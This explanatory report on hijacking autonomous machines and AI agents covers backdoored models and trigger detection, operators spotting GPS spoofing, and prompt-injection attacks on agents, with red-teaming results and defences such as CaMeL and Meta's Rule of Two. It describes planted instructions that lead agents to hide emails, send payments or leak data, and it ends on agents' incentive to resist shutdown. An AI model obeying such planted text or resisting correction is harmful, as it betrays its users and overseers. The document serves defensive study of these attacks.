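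A programmer who suspects tampering can compare a program with an earlier version, read the lines that changed and delete the malicious ones. A learned backdoor can't be removed this way, because it lies in the combined effect of many weights. Legitimate retraining also changes the weights, so comparing them with the previous version doesn't show which changes are malicious. There is also no exact description of correct behaviour to check the model against, as there was for the software that the HACMS researchers verified.

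The TrojAI teams developed two main ways to search for backdoors. One is to look for unusual statistical patterns in the weights, which is fast but works best on small models and when the defender has similar clean models for comparison. The other, trigger inversion, is to work backwards from a model's behaviour to reconstruct an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably more successful, but takes far more computing power. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs.

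Even a reconstructed trigger can be hard to interpret. One TrojAI team entered a competition to recover known triggers from an image model, and 100 people tried to identify each reconstruction from a list of eight options. 92% correctly identified one of the team's reconstructions as a clownfish, but only 3% identified another as an apple.

Models also develop similar weaknesses by accident. If nearly all the cows in a model's training images stand on grass, the model may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An adversary may be able to exploit this shortcut like a planted trigger, and an investigator may be unable to tell sabotage from poor training. Defences that work on one type of model often fail on another, so they may not work on robot models that combine images, language and movement.

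Even after finding a backdoor in a model, nobody can yet be certain of removing it without damaging the model's other abilities. The safest response is probably to go back to an older model or train a new one on data that the maker trusts, which usually takes much longer than patching firmware.

### No known case in the field

There is no public record of an adversary using poisoned training data to take over a vehicle, drone or robot in the field. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". They had also run their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

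The known incidents are cruder. Attackers have uploaded model files that run malicious code. This is ordinary malware and, like tampered plug-ins for AI agents, it works without the model learning anything. An intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code.

The lack of known cases is somewhat reassuring, since an adversary who can tamper with firmware or steal a password has easier options than poisoning training data. But a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger, and the available tools would probably miss many backdoors in large models. Field attacks of this kind are therefore unproven but possible.

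### What helps, and what each measure misses

A maker can keep a provenance record that lists the source and fingerprint of every batch of training data and every model it builds on. If someone later finds that a source was poisoned, the record shows which machines have a model trained on it. Fingerprints also show whether a web page or file has changed since the maker first checked it, but they don't help if the material was already poisoned by then.

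Signing protects a model file on its way to the machine, just as it protects firmware, but it can't detect a backdoor that the model learned before the maker signed the file.

In a staged release, the maker first sends an update to a small part of the fleet. If it goes to 100 of 10,000 robotaxis for a week, a fault that shows up in ordinary driving affects 1% of them. A backdoor that activates only on a trigger will pass this trial unnoticed, so staged release works best against clumsy tampering and honest mistakes. When the update fixes a serious flaw, staging it also leaves the other 9,900 cars vulnerable for another week.

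Makers should test the final model as well as its ingredients, given what Clarke and colleagues found about mixtures. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team of attackers or a certification body test models before anyone uses them in critical systems. They also recommend continuous monitoring afterwards, because they think no single safeguard is enough. A separate run-time monitor can still keep the machine within its limits if every test misses a backdoor.

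Using several suppliers limits how much of a fleet an adversary can reach through one of them. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 vehicles and each supplier has a 1% chance per year of delivering a model with a backdoor. With one supplier, the chance that all the vehicles are compromised is 1% a year. With two independent suppliers that each equip half the fleet, that chance falls to 0.01%, but the chance that at least one supplier delivers a backdoor rises to almost 2%. The average number of compromised vehicles stays at 100 a year. Using several suppliers therefore helps most when the owner fears losing the whole fleet at once, as an army or a city that depends on robotaxis might.

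The two suppliers also have to be independent in practice. If both suppliers started from the same pre-trained model or dataset, a backdoor in it could reach every vehicle.

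## Do human operators notice a takeover, and how many machines fail together?

In his case against autonomous weapons, Scharre assumes that a person watching a machine will notice when it goes wrong, and that people, unlike copies of one program, rarely make the same mistake at the same moment. Experiments and accident reports only partly support each assumption.

### Checking the map against the camera

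The most relevant experiments used RESCHU-SA, a simulator that Duke University researchers built to study how one person supervises several drones under attack. The drones fly themselves. A map shows the position each drone reports, and a video shows the ground below its true position. If an attacker feeds a drone false GPS positions, the map and the video stop matching.

Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, tested 36 people, who each ran one high-workload and one low-workload mission. Their main job was to get the drones to their targets in time and complete a visual task at each one. At random moments the simulator prompted them to check a drone's position. They could then open its camera feed, compare it with the map and report whether the position was right.

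The participants made 641 checks and used three methods:

| What they compared | Share of checks | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Overall they were wrong about 17% of the time. That figure combines missed attacks with false alarms.

*Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018) reported that people using the same simulator caught more than 80% of the attacks in 65% of sessions. But 17% of participants lost at least one drone because they judged an attack wrongly. A later analysis, *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019), identified two dominant strategies and found no significant difference in how often they led to correct detection.

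The place and timing of a check may matter more. Elfar and colleagues modelled a mission in which the attacker pushes the drone off course a little at each step. The longer the operator went without checking, the lower the guaranteed chance of a correct answer, because the attacker had more time to move the drone somewhere that looked like the place on the map. The team's software therefore planned routes over distinctive ground and told the operator when to look. Even so, the mission needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching the target against the worst possible attack.

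A 17% error rate is a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose operators make 1,000 checks, one of which involves a spoofed drone, and are wrong 17% of the time whether or not there is an attack. They would raise about 170 false alarms and have an 83% chance of catching the attack. If two operators' errors were independent, requiring both to agree before raising an alarm would cut the false alarms to about 29, but would also cut the chance of catching the attack to 69%. The first response to an alarm has to be a minor step, such as a second look, because an owner can't abandon a mission every time there is a false alarm.

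The Duke participants also knew that attacks were possible, and the simulator signaled when to look. The experiments therefore show how well people can check a position, but not how often they would think to check it.

### When nobody tells the pilot to look

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, gave pilots no such prompt. They put 30 student pilots in a simulated light aircraft and falsified its navigation data in three scenarios. In one, a pilot who trusted the main display would head for the wrong airport. In another, the false data pointed towards the wrong runway in bad weather. In the third, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off.

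The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. The most experienced group took 42 seconds and the beginners 52. Experienced pilots also handled the attacks better and were more likely to radio for help when unsure. But all 30 seem to have first assumed that an instrument had failed, rather than that somebody was deceiving them.

A pilot who mistakes an attack for a broken instrument may respond wrongly, for example by continuing to trust other displays that use the same false signal.

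Durieux and colleagues left out alarms and air traffic control, either of which might have helped the pilots in a real flight. However, their simulator made the task easier than in real flight because it couldn't falsify the moving map. In the first scenario, the pilots could have seen their correct position on the map, but they spent about 71% of their viewing time on the main flight data.

A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 1.3 kilometres in 46.7 seconds. That is probably soon enough to save a survey drone over farmland, but not one flying close to a crowd. The crew of the yacht that Humphreys's team diverted never noticed, even with several people on the bridge.

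An adversary can also exploit people who do notice warnings. In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) had 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 respond to simulated attacks on three safety systems: one that warns of nearby aircraft, one that warns of approaching ground and one that guides landings. The attacks led to abandoned landings, avoidance manoeuvres and diversions. In 38% of cases, the pilots switched off the attacked system. Doing so is sensible when a system keeps raising false alarms, but it leaves the aircraft without that system's protection if a real danger follows.

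### One person watching many machines

A pilot who flies one drone watches its video all the time, but a supervisor with many drones has to divide that attention. If a supervisor looks at each of n machines for t seconds in turn, a problem that begins at a random moment goes unseen for n × t / 2 seconds on average. Waymo has 43 robotaxis for each remote assistant on duty. With that many machines and ten seconds for each, the average delay would be about three and a half minutes and the longest over seven.

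Waymo's assistants respond to cars that request help rather than checking each car in turn, so they may never look at a hijacked car that sends no request. The company may still detect the hijacking by other means, such as software that flags unusual routes.

In a small side test, Elfar and colleagues saw how time pressure affected people's judgment. They showed people an aerial picture of a target and two others, and asked which of the two was less likely to be confused with the target. One group said they had so little time that they mostly picked the upper picture without inspecting the lower one, and their choices showed no real preference. A group with enough time preferred the places on the route that the software rated safer.

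Better displays may help operators notice a takeover. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual displays, touch signals and a combination of both, with 18 people monitoring self-driving ground vehicles and drones for rare hazards. But the hazards were not attacks, and the study measured awareness and workload with standard rating scales, so its results don't show how many takeovers a supervisor would miss.

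### Could software do the noticing?

Automatic detectors don't lapse in attention as human operators do, and they can be much faster. *Detection-Aware Delayed Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV GNSS Spoofing Mitigation* describes one that compares the satellite position with an estimate from the drone's camera and motion sensors. A single small disagreement could be noise, so the software adds up disagreements over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. It also waits before using new satellite data, so that a false position doesn't immediately corrupt the drone's own estimate.

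In one bench test, the false position drifted by half a metre per second, and the detector raised the alarm after about nine seconds, when the error was still less than five metres. A person comparing a map with a video would be unlikely to notice an error that small. The drone was sitting still indoors, which makes the drift easier to detect than in gusty air, and the result isn't directly comparable with the student pilots' 46.7 seconds.

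Elfar and colleagues point out that an attacker who has compromised enough of the sensors can evade detectors by introducing errors so gradually that the readings never disagree by a suspicious amount. The Duke approach avoids this problem by using the view of the ground, which the attacker hasn't altered.

A machine can use that view too. *Towards the Detection of GPS Spoofing Attacks against Drones* proposes a detector that analyses video from a small drone's built-in camera, so the drone needs no extra parts. Much of what the Duke participants contributed therefore came from having video that the drone already has. A person may still be better at recognising an unfamiliar place or thinking of an explanation the programmers didn't foresee, and is unlikely to share a flaw with the drone's vision model.

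One compromise is for software to warn of an attack and a person to decide how to respond. Researchers from the University of Virginia and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, tried this with military drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. In tabletop simulations, software detected attacks and suggested remedies, such as switching from GPS to a less accurate but more trusted inertial system. The pilots found the detection useful, but some reacted in ways the researchers hadn't expected. A detector that works in the laboratory should therefore also be tested with the people who will receive its warnings.

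### The Patriot crew's minute

The 2003 Patriot shootdowns show the danger of requiring a person to confirm a machine's judgment without a second source of information. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery mistook it for a missile that homes in on radars and shot it down, killing both of the jet's crew.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists a chain of causes. The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria for this kind of missile, based on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft should have identified itself by answering an electronic query, but its transponder had a fault that the crew didn't know about. The battery could have sent a second, unencrypted query,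 but nobody had loaded the codes.

The operators then had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They also had no voice or data links of their own to headquarters, because the equipment was still on its way from the United States, and could reach headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly.

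American investigators found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in perceived self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If the symbol on the screen had been right, waiting might have killed them. But the British inquiry concluded that a delay would probably have prevented the accident, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A pause could therefore have helped even if the operators had used no judgment of their own.

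Additional human operators give little extra protection if they all share the same misleading information. In April 2003, the operators of two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook a US Navy jet for an Iraqi missile, and the jet's pilot died, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In December 2024, an American warship shot down another Navy jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both pilots ejected safely.

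Nobody attacked these systems, but the operators would presumably have been just as ready to believe the same picture on the screen if an adversary had created it.

### Ten expected losses, two different risks

Noticing a takeover matters most when many machines are compromised together. Suppose two owners each have 1,000 machines. In the first fleet, each machine has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. In the second, all the machines share one flaw, and there is a 1% chance each year that an adversary exploits it against all of them. Both owners should expect to lose 10 machines a year on average, but the first will usually lose about 10, while the second will lose either none or all 1,000.

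| In one year | Independent flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of losing none | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than 20 | Under 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | Practically zero | 1% |

The owner with independent flaws loses a few machines nearly every year, and so learns about the problem and can budget for it. With a shared flaw, the owner has a 90% chance of going ten years without a loss, so a clean record is poor evidence that a uniform fleet is safe.

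Which fleet is preferable depends on what the machines can do. If each loss costs $50,000 and harms nobody, a large company may not care much whether the losses happen together or separately. But if the machines are armed or carry passengers, 1,000 simultaneous takeovers could be far worse than 1,000 separate ones, because police, hospitals and the owner's staff can handle only a limited number at once.

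Human supervision is an example of that limit. One person may easily supervise 43 machines that rarely need attention. But if all 43 go wrong at once and each takes a minute to deal with, the supervisor will need 43 minutes to deal with them all.

Two robotaxi cases show that a fault can reach a large part of a uniform fleet even without an attacker. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan. Spooky (2026), in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*, relayed the traffic police's account and reported that some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside. The cause was unknown. In June 2026, nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis were recalled after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites, according to Miller (2026) in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction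 zones*.

### Piloted fleets share parts too

This arithmetic is the same whether a person or the machine makes the decisions. The 1.4 million vehicles that Fiat Chrysler recalled after the Jeep hack had human drivers. Unitree's robots shared a set of keys, which would have been just as dangerous if a pilot had steered each robot.

Machines in a remotely piloted fleet also share control stations. Suppose 20 stations each control 50 of the 1,000 machines. An intruder who steals one station's password can take over 50 machines, while one who finds a flaw in the software that all 20 stations run may be able to take over all 1,000.

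Autonomy adds a driving model to the parts that all machines in a fleet share. If the shared firmware and the driving model each have a 1% chance of being exploited per year, the chance of a fleet-wide takeover is about 2% per year. A piloted fleet with the same firmware risk and a 1% risk in its control software would be equally exposed. The real figures are unknown, and they depend on the quality of the designs as well as the number of shared parts.

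Pilots can still limit the damage from a shared flaw if the flaw only produces bad information. Suppose a faulty vision model marks a wrong target for 1,000 pilots, and each independently has an 83% chance of rejecting it, the accuracy rate from the Duke study. About 170 pilots would accept the error, whereas 1,000 autonomous machines with the same flaw would all act on it. This is the strongest part of Scharre's argument about human variety. The independence is doubtful, though, because people with the same training and the same screen are less varied than they look. The April 2003 operators failed together, and all of Durieux's student pilots seem to have made the same wrong first guess.

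Against tampered firmware that overrides their orders, 1,000 pilots can do little more than report the problem sooner.

### What diversity costs

Using several designs limits mass failure in the same way as using several suppliers. If 1,000 machines are split equally among four designs, each with an independent 1% chance of being exploited in a year, the chance of losing all of them that year is one in 100 million, compared with one in 100 for a single design. The average loss is 10 machines a year in both cases.

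But four designs need four sets of engineers, tests, spare parts and updates. If the budget stays the same, each design gets less scrutiny, and its chance of exploitation might double to 2%. The average loss would then double to 20 machines a year, and the chance of losing at least one whole design would be nearly 8%. The chance of losing half the fleet or more would be about 0.2%, compared with 1% for the single design. The owner would face a lower risk of catastrophe but more frequent smaller disasters, each involving at least 250 hijacked weapons.

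Diversity can also help an attacker who needs only one machine. A kidnapper who will settle for any car in the fleet can choose the weakest of the four designs.

Some kinds of diversity are much cheaper than a second design. Giving every machine its own keys, as Templeton proposed, costs little. Different stations can have different passwords and administrators. A separate team can write the small program that enforces speed limits and boundaries, which makes it less likely to share a mistake with the main software. An owner with limited money should probably take these steps first, and pay for a second vision model or flight computer only where losing the whole fleet would be intolerable.

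### What a person adds

A person helps most when they have information the attacker doesn't control. The Duke participants had it because the simulator falsified the drones' positions but not the video. An intruder in a drone's firmware might falsify both, leaving participants to compare false positions with false video. A remote supervisor might get independent information from a second camera with its own radio, someone on the ground or a call to air traffic control.

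Requiring a person's approval also gives a machine's sensors more time to correct a mistake, as they probably would have done with the Tornado. A timer could provide the same delay, but a person can decide when waiting is too dangerous.

An operator with neither information nor time can add only formal approval, which may help a court decide who is responsible but does nothing to stop a takeover. The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little reason to doubt the screen and only a minute to find one. ARI's proposed minimum of five seconds before an autonomous weapon may use lethal force would give an operator even less time.

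Owners can find out how much their own operators help detect attacks by slipping false data into exercises without warning and counting how often the operators catch it. In Smith and colleagues' simulator study, 93% of the airline pilots who faced simulated attacks thought this kind of training could be valuable.

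## What this means for protecting AI agents from hijacking

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools on a user's behalf. It may answer email, search the web, write programs or pay bills. An adversary can hijack an agent in the same sense that they can hijack a drone, and its main parts correspond roughly to those of an uncrewed vehicle.

| Uncrewed vehicle | AI agent | What an adversary might do |
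|---|---|---|
| Command link | The user's instructions | Steal the user's login and give orders |
| Sensors | Web pages, emails and the results that tools return | Write something misleading for the agent to read |
| Supply chain | Plug-ins and the model itself | Tamper with a plug-in or poison the training data |
| Remote pilot | The person who approves the agent's actions | Make a harmful action look routine |

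Much of the earlier evidence also applies to AI agents. Someone who steals a user's login has the user's full authority, like an intruder at a drone's control station, and a poisoned model can carry a backdoor whether it drives a car or sorts email. But the case for disconnected machines assumes that orders are separate from observations, and that assumption doesn't hold for AI agents.

### Orders and observations in the same text

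A drone receives orders by radio and pictures through a camera, and different software handles each. A false picture can mislead the drone but can't normally give it an order, although the robots in the CHAI experiments did obey written signs. Most AI agents run on a language model, which takes in one long sequence of text containing the developer's rules, the user's request and everything the agent has read since.

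Prompt injection hijacks an AI agent by planting an instruction in something the agent will read. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that it "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

Developers can label outside text and train the model to give the user's instructions priority. This helps, but the model learns the priority from examples, so it may fail on text unlike those examples. Authentication on a command link is more dependable because a simple program discards a forged order before anything can act on it.

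Removing the user therefore doesn't stop an attacker from sending orders to an agent. A drone without a command link has no channel for receiving orders, but an agent working alone overnight still reads web pages, any of which may contain an order. To get the protection Templeton wanted for his disconnected car, an owner would have to stop the agent from reading anything a stranger could have written. That might suit an agent that works only on a company's own files, but it would make an email assistant nearly useless.

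Templeton's argument that attacks on sensors stay local also fails for AI agents. A doctored road sign affects only the cars that pass it, but agents all over the world can read the same web page. If 100,000 agents read a page with a planted instruction that works one time in 1,000, the attacker hijacks about 100 of them, with no extra work for each.

### How often prompt injection works

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes early tests on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The agent had an ordinary task in a simulated setting, such as an office or a bank, and came across text containing instructions to do something harmful.

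The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in the office setting. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on other office tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the setting an agent works in. Defences tested only against fixed attacks have generally done worse against attackers who adapt.

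CAISI also repeated its attacks 25 times for each of five harmful tasks, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Since the average reached only 80%, the agent must have resisted some of the attacks nearly every time. The tasks also differed greatly in harm, since sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program both counted as successes.

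*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later and much larger test, a public competition with $40,000 in prizes in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make the assistant mark an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it.

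Attacks succeeded against every model at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with 0.5% of attacks on it succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least, with 8.5%. Across all models, about 3% of attacks succeeded. The number of successful attacks rose steadily throughout the competition, so participants didn't seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

The competition was easier for attackers than real life in some ways, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. But they had only one turn to trick the agent, and many were inexperienced. A few skilled participants achieved a disproportionate share of the successes, so an expert would probably succeed more often than the average participant did.

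Some attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that beat a resistant model were particularly likely to beat weaker ones, but not the other way round. Using agents from two companies may therefore give less protection than buying drone parts from two independent suppliers.

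Developers now publish their own measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table's figures come from VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder for the two later Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for the GPT models. Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition, maintains the benchmark.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
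|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% |
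| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6%, so an owner needs a figure for the kind of work the agent will do. Comparing Claude with GPT is risky because the two companies may have used different sets of Gray Swan attacks.

Newer models are clearly harder to hijack. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on all its prompt injection tests. But OpenAI's benchmark figures come from attacks people had devised by April 2026, several months before Astra's release. They are better evidence of resistance to known attacks than of resistance to someone who studies the new model. The Decoder notes that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

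### Assuming the model will be fooled

HACMS researchers gave their hackers control of a drone's camera software but made sure that software couldn't command the motors. An agent's designer can similarly assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and restrict what a fooled model can do.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) extend this into a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. Filters that look for attacks make them harder, but an attacker may be able to fool the filter as well as the agent. They describe six designs that limit what the agent can do.

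| Design | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can do only what the list allows |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading outside data | Planted text can still alter the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | A document can still get itself misclassified |
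| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | The text passed between them may be false |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and ordinary software runs it | As with a fixed plan, data can still be false |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | It addresses malicious text in the request, not in outside data |

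How much capability an agent loses under these designs depends on the task. An assistant asked to send today's schedule to the boss can plan everything in advance, so it loses almost none. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer look at the first results and decide whether to search again. An instruction such as "do whatever the email asks" is incompatible with these designs because it gives the sender the user's authority.

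### An email that cannot send money

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, is a detailed version of the code-then-execute design. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to read the latest email from her plumber and tell her what he wants. A thief has broken into the plumber's account and added an instruction to send money to a stranger. An ordinary agent with access to Maria's bank might obey it. With CaMeL, the assistant works in four steps:

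1. A privileged model sees Maria's request and a list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has it summarised and shows Maria the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a label recording where the text came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and writes the summary. The planted instruction may fool this model, but it has no tools and can't add a step to the program.
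4. The interpreter shows Maria the summary. The program contains no payment, so no money moves.

The thief can still put false information in the summary, such as a claim that the plumber has a new bank account. The fixed plan no longer protects Maria if she then asks the assistant to pay the bill, because the new program will properly include a payment but use the account number from the thief's email.

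This is why CaMeL keeps the labels attached to each piece of data and checks a policy before each tool use. Maria's policy might allow payments only to accounts she has saved herself. The label shows that this account number came from an email, so the interpreter blocks the payment, however convincing the email was. The Little Bird helicopter needed the same two protections. Isolation kept its camera software away from the controls, but the mission software still had to check the camera's data.

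Someone has to write a good policy. If Maria's policy allows any payment under $100, the thief can ask for $99. A very strict policy would stop her from paying anyone new, so she'd need a separate way to add an account, such as typing in a number from a paper invoice.

### What CaMeL costs and where it leaks

AgentDojo, the set of simulated settings that CAISI used, is also the main test of CaMeL. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the AgentDojo attacks while the agent completes its tasks about as well as before. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and expect it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs.

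Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly studied teams of agents, in which a coordinating agent assigns jobs to specialists. They built a version of AgentDojo for such teams and tested it with five language models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection. They switched off the data policies for these tests, so the figures show the effect of the fixed plans without those policies.

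The remaining 0.2% matters because it comes with a structural weakness. In one demonstration with three agents, all protected by CaMeL, a coordinator asked one agent to fetch information about job applicants from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator correctly treated the fetched information as untrusted, but then included the summary in its written request to the second agent. The summary contained text that an attacker had planted in the database. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

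One agent had passed on an observation, and another had treated it as an order simply because it came from an agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any team organised this way has the same weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. They propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, much as a drone has separate inputs for its radio and its camera. With this change, none of the attacks in their tests succeeded. The agents became somewhat less useful, though the loss was small for the strongest models.

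### Meta's Rule of Two

Few developers will rebuild an agent around CaMeL, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers them a simpler test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities:

- reading untrusted material
- reaching sensitive systems or private data
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Maria's assistant would have all three if it could read her email, see her bank account and make payments. She could remove one by letting it read only messages from people she trusts. That would keep out most strangers, but not the thief, who is using the account of a plumber she trusts. Cutting the assistant off from the bank, or approving each payment herself, would protect her better.

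Meta also suggests that an email assistant could send messages freely if they go only to trusted recipients. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked assistant could still email a colleague and ask them to approve something risky or ignore a security alert. The message would stay within the company and come from a familiar address.

Meta acknowledges that an agent can follow the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. One big advantage of the rule over training a model to resist attacks is that a developer can check whether an agent follows it by listing what the agent has access to, without guessing what an attacker will write.

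### Approval as the remote pilot's job

Asking a person to approve each action gives the agent something like a remote pilot, with the same weaknesses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Someone who isn't a programmer can't judge a list of computer commands, and an attacker can make harmful commands look innocuous. Even a careful reader may miss private data hidden in an ordinary-looking email.

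OpenAI's tests suggest that requiring a user's approval helps most when an agent would otherwise make many mistakes. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. With a policy on when to pause and ask the user, the rate fell to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy did not reduce Astra's leaks of private data, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%.

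These tests mostly measured carelessness. Hijacking is a different problem because the model determines when to request approval, so an attacker who controls its decisions may be able to stop those requests. Building the approval step into the payment tool is safer because no money can then move without approval.

The person also needs information that the attacker hasn't altered, like the drone video the Duke participants had. An approval screen that shows only the agent's own description, such as "pay the plumber", gives them nothing to check it against. Thousands of the attacks in the competition left no trace in the agent's final answer. Maria would do better with a screen from her bank that shows the account number, the registered owner's name and whether she has paid that account before.

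### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool*, 2026). North Korean hackers are the suspects. According to Binance, the attackers used a fake job interview and a tampered tool for software developers, and misused Binance's own AI tool (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). These methods helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the company's wallets, in an intrusion that took months (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026). Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October.

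Commentators disagree about how much the AI mattered. On 30 October, four days before Binance's account became public, Eric Schiffer predicted a "bloodbath of AI hacking" in an interview for Sinkewicz (2026), *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames staff who let AI write their programs.

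An expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* said the theft exposed the risk from poor security around workplace AI as well as from fake interviews. The victim's own AI tools became part of the hack.

In Binance's account, the AI tool was one step among several. Fake recruiters and tampered software are old methods and might have been enough without the AI tool. But an internal tool that can reach many systems can save an intruder the work of finding a way from one system to the next.

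The right defence depends on how the attackers controlled the tool. If they used prompt injection, planting text for it to read, a design like CaMeL could have limited the damage. If they used an engineer's login, their orders looked like they came from the tool's proper user, so keeping untrusted text away from it, as Meta recommends for internal coding agents, would have made no difference. Only limits on what any single engineer could order would have helped, such as requiring a second person to approve large transfers.

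### Whose orders should count?

Isolating an AI agent doesn't protect it from someone who has stolen its user's login. If the agent obeys every order from the account, it will obey the thief. Making it ignore all orders would stop the thief from using it, but would also prevent its owner from correcting it. Machines with a stop command have the same problem, but it is harder to solve for AI agents because they can form their own view about whether an order is legitimate.

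*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to change it or shut it down. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. The paper looks for a way to build an agent that would neither resist the use of its shutdown button nor try to get the button pressed. None of the methods it examines meets all its requirements.

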